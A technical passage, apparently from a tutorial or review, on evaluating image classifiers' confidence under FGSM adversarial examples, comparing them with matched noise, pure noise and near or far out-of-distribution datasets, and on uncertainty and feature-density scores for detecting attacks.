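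Making an adversarial image more probable helps the network classify it correctly, at least when the attack wasn't designed around the defence. PixelDefend replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable value under the PixelCNN, within a fixed limit. With a limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, this raised accuracy on the FGSM examples from 15% to 46%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The repaired images were still less probable than clean ones. Kindermans and Staats report that later attacks defeated defences of this kind. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning a good model of the manifold, and still consider the off-manifold explanation sound.

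### Misleading inputs on the manifold

Networks can also fail on inputs that are certainly on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere the point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

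Gilmer and colleagues then found errors with an iterative attack that returned the point to its own sphere after every step. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The errors were too rare for random testing to find, but an attacker could reach one nearby from almost any starting point.

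They also proved that for any model, even a small error rate means that most points are close to an error. If a model correctly classifies a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.21.

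Such errors are not inevitable, because a simpler network suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data. It is also unclear how far the result applies to pictures. Kindermans and Staats point out that nobody can see a point in 500 dimensions, so "imperceptible" has no meaning for this task.

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors in more familiar images. For each class, they trained a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into an image, then attacked the classifier by changing those numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were also much harder to find than ordinary adversarial changes. Networks with lower test error made fewer on-manifold errors, and Stutz and colleagues conclude that these are ordinary test errors found by deliberate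 search. The success of pixel attacks hardly depended on test error, so the two kinds of example seem to reveal different weaknesses.

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) used computer graphics to control the distribution exactly. The researchers trained networks on about 500,000 images of three-dimensional objects with random camera and lighting settings. They then took images that a network classified correctly and searched for small changes to these settings that would cause an error while staying within the training range. Changing the camera worked in 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83% in its position, and changing the lighting worked in 42%. The networks' accuracy on new views of familiar objects was only 58% to 82%, so errors near a correctly classified image are less surprising than they would be for an MNIST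 network. Madan and colleagues classify attacks that add noise to the pixels as out-of-distribution.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, give on-manifold errors a larger role. They applied FGSM to the latent variables of a generative model, so that the sign step changed features of the generated image instead of individual pixels. On CIFAR-10 this left a network with 7.07% accuracy, compared with 15.08% for ordinary FGSM. But with an iterative attack on MNIST, the generative version was weaker, leaving 10.74% accuracy compared with 3.92% for the pixel version. The step sizes are hard to compare, because a small change to the latent variables can change the image a lot.

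In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues compared attacks along the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most with attacks along those in which they vary least, limiting both to the same Euclidean length. Under this limit, attacks confined to the 500 most variable directions did more damage, reducing accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for attacks confined to the 500 least variable.

This appears to conflict with the 94.8% accuracy that Kindermans and Staats found under their on-manifold attack. The most likely reason is that the two studies define the manifold differently. Kindermans and Staats knew theirs exactly and recomputed the label after every change. Xiao and colleagues had to approximate theirs with a flat surface through the directions in which the photographs vary most, and that surface also contains blends of photographs that no camera would take. Some of their on-manifold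 examples may therefore lie off the true manifold. A network trained on 66 million perfectly labelled curves may also have far fewer on-manifold errors than one trained on 50,000 photographs.

These studies show that a network can misclassify inputs that lie within its training distribution. A network that lowered its confidence whenever an image left the manifold would still be confident on many of the errors that Madan and colleagues found. None of the studies shows that ordinary FGSM examples lie on the manifold, because they find on-manifold errors by restricting the search to the manifold, and FGSM has no such restriction.

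### Real but fragile features

On another account, the network isn't necessarily making a mistake about the data. In *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image datasets contain patterns that help to predict the class but that people can't perceive. As Kindermans and Staats summarise the view, a classifier can respond to these patterns, so the directions in which an attacker can push it are not necessarily erroneous. The patterns are fragile because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them. Under the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, the change doesn't have to be meaningful, because many small effects on the logit add up.

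In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image with an iterative attack until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, and it classified unaltered, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The visible content of the training images did not match their labels, so the network must have learned something useful from the adversarial changes.

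If FGSM changes work in the same way, an altered 4 contains real evidence for two digits, with its visible shape indicating a 4 and a faint pattern indicating, for example, a 9. Both occur in the training data, though rarely together. The image as a whole could still be improbable, but the network's confidence in the 9 would partly reflect a real link in the dataset between that pattern and 9s.

The experiment used a targeted iterative attack, so it does not show that every adversarial change carries such evidence. Ordinary FGSM takes a single untargeted step that moves weakly relevant pixels as far as important ones, so its changes may contain less of the useful pattern.

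Kindermans and Staats are confident that the artificial data in their curve-drawing task contain no spurious correlations for a network to exploit, but small pixel changes still fooled the network on most images. This suggests that a network can be vulnerable without hidden cues in the data. They do not claim to have refuted Ilyas and colleagues, because some adversarial errors remained after they controlled for the manifold, and fragile features could have caused those.

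### What to ask of a model's confidence

Each reading sets a different standard for the model. If an FGSM example is a recognisable member of its class, a good model should give the right label with high confidence. If the change carries real evidence for another class, the model should still give the right label but with some doubt. If the example is outside the data distribution, the model should reject it, either by declining to answer or by giving all the classes similar probabilities. The table applies these standards to four possible answers for an altered image of a 4.

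| Model's answer | If the image is simply a 4 | If the change carries evidence for a 9 | If the image is foreign to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with confidence 0.98 | Good | Too confident | Should have rejected it |
| 4 with confidence 0.60, and 0.35 on 9 | Too doubtful | Good | Should have rejected it |
| About 0.1 on every digit | Fails to recognise the digit | Too doubtful | Good |
| 9 with confidence 0.97 | Confidently wrong | Confidently wrong | Confidently wrong |

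The last answer is bad by all three standards, so a high average confidence on successful FGSM examples is a bad result. The right AUROC between clean and FGSM inputs depends on the standard. If the model should recognise the altered digits as easily as the clean ones, the AUROC should be about 0.5, because confidence would be the same on both groups. It should be close to 1 if the model should reject the altered digits. Accuracy should be reported with the AUROC, because a model that misread every altered digit with its usual confidence would also score about 0.5.

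Song and colleagues defend the strictest standard. In a security setting, they assume that a classifier cannot predict reliably on any input outside the training distribution, and they use the PixelCNN to detect such inputs because they do not trust the classifier's own uncertainty. This protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it also rejects many harmless inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A rule that rejected every image above 4.5 bits would discard only 1.75% of clean images but nearly 99% of those with random noise. The classifier labelled about 8,730 of the 10,000 noisy images correctly, and at most 126 of these could pass the rule, so the rule would discard at least 8,600 correct answers.

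The first standard seems the most reasonable for testing recognition with a small step size, provided that people still give the original label without hesitation. The second becomes more suitable as the step grows and the change starts to resemble another class. Rejection makes sense where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. A researcher who chooses rejection because FGSM examples are improbable should also expect low confidence on matched noise, which is improbable for the same reason.

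## Choosing the noisy and out-of-distribution inputs to compare with

Suppose a network's average confidence is 0.99 on clean digits and 0.80 on FGSM examples. The direction of the change may have caused the fall, or any change of that size might have lowered confidence as much. Matched noise helps to separate these possibilities because it changes the same image by the same amount in a random direction. It is also hard to judge whether 0.80 is low without knowing the network's confidence on images that show no digit. Pure noise and a different dataset both provide such images. Pure noise has no image content, while a different dataset keeps the structure of real images, such as connected shapes and smooth edges, but replaces the classes.

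### Matched noise

The simplest matched noise changes each pixel by ε, as FGSM does, but with random signs. Before clipping, the noisy and adversarial inputs differ only in the signs of these changes.

The toy classifier, with its 784 weights of ±0.05, shows how much that pattern matters. With ε = 0.1, each pixel moves the logit up or down by 0.005. FGSM makes all 784 changes in the same direction, for a total of 3.92. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and their total averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. FGSM's total is √784, or 28, times that standard deviation. Confidence on the clean image is 0.88, and random noise usually leaves it between 0.87 and 0.89. To cause an error, the noise would have to lower the logit by 2, more than 14 standard deviations.

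FGSM fools this classifier once ε passes 0.051. If we ignore the limits of the pixel range, random noise would need an ε of 0.61 to fool it in even 1% of attempts.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers with d input features, the random noise needed to cause errors is longer than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers partly random changes, where an attacker picks the worst direction within m randomly chosen dimensions. This reduces the factor to about √(d/m). For a digit image with 784 pixels and m = 49, the factor falls from 28 to 4, so even a little optimisation makes noise much more harmful. Control inputs should therefore be chosen without any information from the gradient.

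Deep networks show a similar gap. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 87% accurate under random noise but only 15% under FGSM with the same perturbation limit.

Researchers also use other kinds of noise, which match FGSM less exactly. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε has about the same Euclidean length as the FGSM change, but it moves roughly a third of the pixels by more than ε. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε stays within the per-pixel limit but is only 58% as long as the FGSM change. If a report mentions only "random noise of size ε", readers can't tell which kind was used.

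Clipping can also spoil the match. On a black pixel, clipping cancels every downward change and keeps every upward one, so random noise with ε = 0.25 brightens a black background by 0.125 on average. FGSM may lose more or fewer of its changes, depending on the gradient, so it helps to measure the average length of both perturbations after clipping.

Matched noise also guards against a detector that responds to any change to an image. Such a detector would separate FGSM examples from clean images very well, but it would also reject harmless noisy images. Feinman and colleagues therefore counted both clean images and noisy images with perturbations of equivalent size as inputs their detector should accept.

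### What errors on noisy images imply

A network's error rate on noisy images can predict roughly how far away its nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear model, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the shortest Euclidean distance from the clean image to that boundary. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in every feature, its component towards the boundary also has standard deviation σ, however many features there are. The noise causes an error when this component exceeds d. An error rate of μ therefore gives

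d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is at 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The noise itself is much longer. Its typical length is σ√n, and a CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 features, so the length is about 5.5. The nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. In three dimensions the noise would have a length of only 0.17, and the nearest error would be no surprise.

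The toy classifier gives the same result from the other direction. Its weight vector has length 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, so its boundary is 2/1.4 = 1.43 from the clean image. The random noise that fools it 1% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.61 per pixel, and 2.33 times the unrounded standard deviation is also about 1.43.

To test the relation on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time on each test image, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most results for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The prediction can be less accurate for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an untargeted attack found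 an error with the label "indri" at only 0.024.

They also use a result that holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If the error rate μ on noisy images is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of a misclassified image. In the CIFAR-10 example, a typical noisy image that the network classifies correctly is therefore within about 0.23 of one it misclassifies.

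High accuracy on matched noise thus means that random changes rarely point towards errors, which may still be close to the input. If a network does make errors on matched noise, we should expect FGSM errors at the same ε, and the interesting question is whether confidence falls in both groups.

### Pure noise

Results on pure noise depend heavily on how the noise is generated. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses two sets of 10,000 noise images. Colour values in the first set come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Those in the second come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so about 62% of them fall outside the valid range unless the researcher clips them.

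Goodfellow and colleagues used Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two-thirds of its values are outside the pixel range of a real image. For a network that classifies MNIST digits, a noise input has a typical Euclidean length of 28, compared with about 9 for a digit. The noise therefore differs from a digit in length as well as content, and length alone can raise a network's confidence.

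Their 2014 paper contains an early comparison of FGSM examples with pure noise on several models:

| Model and dataset | FGSM: error rate | FGSM: mean confidence on errors | Pure noise: error rate | Pure noise: mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis network, MNIST | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | No errors |
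| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The step size was 0.25 for MNIST, on a 0–1 scale, and 0.1 for the preprocessed CIFAR-10 images. A wrong label on an FGSM example counted as an error, as did any class probability above 0.5 on noise.

This definition makes the noise column look worse than an ordinary average would. Softmax regression, a linear model with one logit per class, had a mean confidence of 70.8% on its errors, but that excludes the 40% of noise images on which its confidence was 0.5 or less. Its average over all the noise images is between 46% and 62%. The definition hardly matters for the MNIST maxout network, since nearly every noise image counted as an error.

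The errors were also spread very unevenly across classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, half of the false positives were labelled as frogs, and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. An average over 10,000 noise images may therefore reflect the network's general response to noise more than 10,000 independent results. Reporting how often the network predicts each class would show this unevenness.

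The radial basis network behaved differently because each of its outputs is high only near one point in the input space and falls towards zero with distance. It misclassified over half of the FGSM examples, but its confidence on those errors averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The 1.2% can't be compared directly with the softmax figures because the network's outputs don't have to add up to 1. Even so, the drop from its own confidence on clean digits is large, and it shows that a model can misclassify adversarial examples with low confidence.

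Radial basis units are cautious, but Goodfellow and colleagues report that they generalise poorly because their output changes under any significant transformation of the input. The deeper models they built with enough of this caution to resist FGSM had high error even on the training data.

The 2014 comparison has large gaps as a test of confidence. It includes no matched noise or images from other datasets, and it omits the average confidence on clean images for most of the models.

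### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost any input x to a ReLU network and any small number δ, there is a factor α such that the network's confidence on αx is at least 1 − δ.

The scaled input αx eventually stays in one linear region because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, which means that a straight line can't leave a region and later return to it. Within the final region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. Let c be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its probability is

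p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_k − v_c) · x + a_k − a_c))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every (v_k − v_c) · x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows. If three classes have logits of 2α, α and 0, for example, confidence reaches 0.999 at α = 7. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical v_k in any region, and "almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie.

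Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax does not remove the problem, because a larger α cancels the division. The proof does not cover real images, but its construction works surprisingly well within the pixel range. The authors scaled up uniform noise until each network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the result back to the valid range. On all four datasets they tried, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. The median scaling factor for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. After clipping, this factor sets about 88% of the values in a uniform noise image to 1, so a mostly white image with dark specks was enough to produce high confidence.

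Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis networks, where each of the K class probabilities is within a chosen δ of 1/K far enough from every training point. The logits of such a network are weighted sums of terms exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to a training point and γ sets how quickly the term shrinks as r grows. When every term is close to zero, the logits are nearly equal and the softmax is nearly uniform.

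More recent theory suggests that a small architectural change can limit the growth. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded for every input. In their experiments with small networks on one-dimensional data, the outputs of networks with the layer levelled off outside the training range, while networks without it continued the local trend indefinitely. The work concerns regression, and a classifier with bounded outputs can still be highly confident. If one of ten logits exceeds each of the others by 10, the softmax confidence is 0.9996.

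A search can find noise that networks classify with much higher confidence than random noise. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and used PGD to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. Mean confidence rounded to 1.000 on every dataset. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argue that with a robust model, this search should either leave confidence low or turn the noise into something that looks like a real member of the class. Even after adversarial training, they found images for each of the ten digits that were unrecognisable or barely recognisable but that networks classified with 100% confidence. Optimised noise is an attack, so its results belong in a separate group from those for pure noise.

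### Near and far datasets

Images from other datasets vary in how closely they resemble the training data. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes near datasets as similar to the training data in both classes and style, and far ones as different in both. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near, since it contains small colour photographs of 100 other kinds of object. For a digit network, CIFAR-10 is far, and handwritten letters are a natural near set because they have the same pen strokes and plain background.

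The distinction depends on the method used to draw it:

- *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the OpenOOD benchmark, which counts street-view house numbers (SVHN) as far from CIFAR-10.
- *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distances with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It puts the same house numbers in a middle group for CIFAR-10, but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.
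- For ImageNet, OpenOOD sorts the datasets by how hard they are to detect, so it can't serve as evidence that near datasets are harder.

The results of Hein and colleagues show that the order can change between networks. The table gives mean confidence, with the AUROC against clean images in brackets.

| Group | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.991 | 0.949 |
| Near | Letters: 0.821 (0.883) | CIFAR-100: 0.764 (0.856) |
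| Far | Clothing: 0.654 (0.972); grey photographs: 0.492 (0.996) | House numbers: 0.800 (0.850) |
| Pure noise | 0.463 (0.998) | 0.825 (0.827) |

For the digit network, confidence falls steadily as the images become less like digits. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clean digits, it also accepted 37% of letters, 12% of clothing and virtually no noise, so testing it only on noise would miss almost all of its overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs. The CIFAR-10 network is more confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, and more confident still on noise, so testing it only on CIFAR-100 would underestimate its overconfidence.

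Near datasets may contain images that look the same as members of a known class. A handwritten letter O can be identical to a zero, and a lower-case l to a 1, so part of the 0.821 confidence on letters may be justified. The same problem affects much larger test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of the datasets commonly used to test ImageNet networks, more than half of the images contained an object from a known class. If a network has a confidence of 0.95 on known objects and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, and half of the images in the "unfamiliar" set contain known objects, its average confidence on that set will be about 0.73. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it for known classes.

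Changing the dataset usually changes more than the classes. Clothing images contain large grey areas that digits lack, so low confidence on them could be a response to brightness. Leaving one digit out of training and using it as the unfamiliar class would control for this, because the same kind of writers and the same scanning process produced all ten digits. This requires training a separate network on the other nine.

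### Large changes that keep the label

A large change to an image need not reduce the network's confidence, depending on the direction of the change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by requiring the altered image to be at least a given Euclidean distance from the original while the network still gives the original label. The method takes repeated gradient steps that lower the loss for that label, and pushes the image back out whenever it comes closer than the required distance.

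On CIFAR-10 the network gave the original label every time, with a confidence of about 1.0, even for changes of length 16, which are equivalent to moving every colour value by 0.29. At that length the images looked like coloured noise. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 8% at length 16, and participants chose "cannot tell" in 83% of trials.

Borji made a matched control for each image by scaling Gaussian noise to the same length as the adversarial change. At length 16, a second network not used in the attack recognised 48.5% of the altered images but only 14.5% of the controls. The reversed attack therefore preserved more of the class than random noise did, at least for another network. There were too few human results to confirm this. On ImageNet photographs, however, CLIP recognised fewer of the altered images (33%) than of the noisy ones (61%) at the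 largest distance.

A confidence threshold that rejected 5% of clean images rejected none of these altered CIFAR-10 images. Their calibration error was also close to zero, because the study counted the original label as correct even when nobody could see the object. A detector based on distances between the network's internal features caught all of them. But when the attack was modified to keep those distances small, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded almost as often.

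In the pilot, participants recognised only half of the noisy control images at length 5, or about 0.09 per colour value. The sample is tiny, with roughly 12 to 23 judgements per condition, but the result suggests that small photographs with matched noise may become unrecognisable at step sizes that researchers commonly use. A fall in confidence on such images would then be appropriate.

### A recommended set of groups

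The following set covers the main alternatives without much extra work:

| Group | For a digit network | For a CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | MNIST test images | CIFAR-10 test images |
| FGSM | The same images at several values of ε | The same |
| Matched noise | The same images with random changes of ±ε, clipped in the same way | The same |
| Near dataset | Handwritten letters, without those that look like digits | CIFAR-100, checked for known classes |
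| Far dataset | Clothing | House numbers |
| Pure noise | Test images with their pixels shuffled | The same |

Shuffling an image's pixels changes only their arrangement and keeps the image's brightness values and Euclidean length, so it is a cleaner test than Gaussian noise. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images from shuffled training images, although they then smoothed and rescaled them.

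All the groups should use the same network and preprocessing. Each clean image should have both an FGSM version and several matched-noise versions, so that the comparison is between changes to the same image. If the analysis keeps only successful FGSM examples, it should keep only the matched-noise versions of those originals. Otherwise the FGSM group may contain a larger share of images that were already hard for the network to classify.

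Besides comparing every group with the clean one, computing the AUROC between FGSM and matched noise is useful because it measures the effect of the perturbation's direction with its size held fixed. If there is time for only one control, matched noise is the best choice. Pure noise is the easiest group to leave out, since its result depends so much on how the researcher generates it.

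## Choosing a confidence score

The choice of score can reverse the result even when the groups stay the same. Pang, Du and colleagues used two scores in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) to separate clean CIFAR-10 images from successful adversarial examples made by an iterative attack related to FGSM. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.000, so virtually every attacked image received higher confidence than every clean one. A score that compares the network's internal features with those of its training images had an AUROC of 1.000.

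### Scores from one set of probabilities

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k, which is what this comparison means by confidence. Predictive entropy uses all the class probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ K when all K classes are equally likely, which is 3.32 bits for ten digits. A prediction of 0.60 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 9 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Spreading the 0.40 evenly over the nine digits other than 4 raises the entropy to 2.24 bits but leaves the confidence at 0.60. With only two classes, the larger probability determines the smaller one, so ranking images from lowest to highest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest confidence.

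Neither score shows whether an image is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

### Disagreement between versions of a model

Several versions of a model, such as the members of an ensemble or repeated dropout runs, can provide that information. Let p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ be the class probabilities from M versions, and let p̄ be their average. The mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

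I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Smith and Gal interpret this as the amount a person would learn about the model's weights from being told the correct label. Three ensembles, each choosing between two classes, show how it differs from entropy:

| Members' probabilities | Confidence | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half are certain of one class, half of the other | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
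| All give 98/2 in favour of the wrong class | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |

All members of the first ensemble made the same prediction, so learning the label would give no reason to prefer one member over another. This is how a model should respond to a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. In the second ensemble, learning the label would rule out half the members, which is exactly one bit of information. The third ensemble's predictions could come from a successful FGSM example. A clean image that every member classified correctly at 98/2 would get the same three scores, so none of them could distinguish the two images.

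Mutual information is never negative and never exceeds the entropy of the averaged prediction. An attack that raises that prediction's confidence enough therefore also makes mutual information low, even if the attack doesn't target it. At moderate confidence the limit is loose, and members can still disagree.

Some detectors use the variance of the members' probabilities instead. Smith and Gal show that this variance is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. For the three ensembles, the variance summed over both classes is 0, 0.5 and 0, the same pattern as mutual information.

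An evidential model is meant to provide similar information from a single network. It outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, which sets the parameters α_k = e_k + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of class k is α_k/S, where S = Σ α_k. With two classes, the model predicts 50/50 both when it has no evidence and when it has 49 units for each class, but S is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second. A low S should indicate an unfamiliar image, and a high S with an even split should indicate an ambiguous one.

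The evidence total S also misses confident errors. Each α_k is at least 1, so the classes the model did not predict contribute at least K − 1 to S. A prediction with confidence c therefore needs S ≥ (K − 1)/(1 − c). For a digit model that is 97% confident in the wrong digit, S must be at least 300, compared with 10 when the model has no evidence. An FGSM step that produces a confident error must therefore also produce a high evidence total.

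### What mutual information detects

Smith and Gal tested whether mutual information responds to unfamiliar images without using an attack. They blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. First, they encoded both digits with an autoencoder and decoded points between the two encodings, which produced digits of uncertain class. Second, they averaged the pixels, which superimposed one faint digit on another and produced images unlike any in the training data.

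Entropy rose along both paths wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the first path but peaked clearly along the second. The same difference appeared at the midpoints of 3,000 random pairs, so it did not depend on a few chosen digits. The result assumes that the autoencoder's images lie close to the data manifold.

They also mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across the two-dimensional latent space of an autoencoder, where every point can be decoded into an image. Near the training digits, the borders between classes had high entropy and low mutual information, as expected. Farther away were "holes", regions where the network was very confident although the decoded images were nonsense. The network labeled one such image a 2.

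Smith and Gal attribute the holes, where the uncertainty is wrongly low, to the way dropout samples models. Dropout produces variations on one trained network, but very different weights might fit the training data equally well. Combining the predictions of several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes. Smith and Gal suggest that attacks on dropout networks succeed partly by finding these holes.

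Their most realistic test used photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the last layer of a large network trained on ImageNet with a dropout layer and a new classifying layer. They averaged 20 runs for each uncertainty estimate. The attacks were FGSM and two iterative methods, which could change each pixel by at most 5 or 10 on a scale that they do not state. The images to be accepted were ordinary test photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the score was usually higher on attacked images than on these.

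| Attack on the dropout model | Labels changed | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 5 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| FGSM, limit 10 | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Basic iterative method, limit 5 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Basic iterative method, limit 10 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative method, limit 5 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Momentum iterative method, limit 10 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

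Both scores were close to guessing on FGSM. Smith and Gal suspect a connection with the attack's low success rate. One possibility is that failed examples resemble the accepted images, making the group as a whole harder to tell apart from them. But removing the failures did not help mutual information, which had an AUROC of 0.50 at the smaller limit and 0.49 at the larger one on the successful examples alone.

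The iterative attacks made the model more certain than it was on the accepted images, yet its mutual information usually rose. Both can happen if clean photographs are often ambiguous. Suppose every member splits its probability 60/40 between two classes on an unclear photograph. The entropy is 0.97 bits and the mutual information is zero. On an attacked photograph, half the members might give the wrong class a probability of 99.9% and the other half 90%. The entropy is 0.29 bits, but the mutual information is 0.05 bits because the members differ slightly.

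Treating unusually low entropy as the warning sign would separate the iterative examples better than mutual information does, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. But that rule would also flag the clearest clean photographs, and it would fail on FGSM, where its AUROC is only 0.52 to 0.57.

The test provides limited evidence about mutual information in general, for two reasons. Smith and Gal used dropout only in the part they retrained, so all 20 runs received the same features from the earlier layers. If FGSM had already made those features look like a dog's, the runs' predictions were unlikely to differ much. The mixed group also makes it impossible to tell whether the scores failed to separate FGSM examples from clean photographs, from noisy ones or from both.

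### Density and distance in feature space

A network's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of features, φ(x), from which the final layer computes the logits. Feature-based scores measure how close these features are to those of the training images. The final layer may give a confident answer even when the features are far from those of every training image.

Kernel density uses the training images of the predicted class. If there are N of them, x₁ to x_N, the score is

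KD(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution to the density falls with distance. With σ = 1, three training images at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, for a density of 0.39. If they are at distances 2, 2.5 and 3 instead, the density is 0.007.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the individual training images with the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

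M(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, a shift of 1 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 4. Because of the minus sign, images whose features are closer to the training data get higher scores.

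Feinman and colleagues combined kernel density with the variance of the predictions over 50 dropout runs. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly, and gave each one a noisy partner whose Gaussian noise had the same average Euclidean length as the attack. This allows the comparison that the cats-and-dogs test lacks. The table gives the share of FGSM examples that looked more suspicious than their own clean or noisy version:

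| Dataset | Variance higher than clean | Variance higher than noisy | Density lower than clean | Density lower than noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.2% | 79.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 69.6% |

An uninformative score would give about 50%. Both scores therefore respond to the direction of the FGSM change as well as its size, although the effect on CIFAR-10 is modest. When noise replaces the clean image, the percentage falls more for the variance than for the density, which suggests that the variance reacts more to disturbance of any kind.

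The variance and density scores can fail on different attacks. Feinman and colleagues ran an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 well past the point where the label changed. Only 4.0% of the resulting images had higher variance than the originals, but 98.8% had lower density. They therefore trained a logistic regression on both scores, using labelled examples from all the attacks. Its AUROC for distinguishing FGSM images from clean and noisy images combined was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 on house numbers.

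The weaker result on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a smaller step. The average FGSM change there had a Euclidean length of 2.74, or about 0.05 per colour value. On house numbers, which have the same number of colour values, it was 7.08, or about 0.13 per value.

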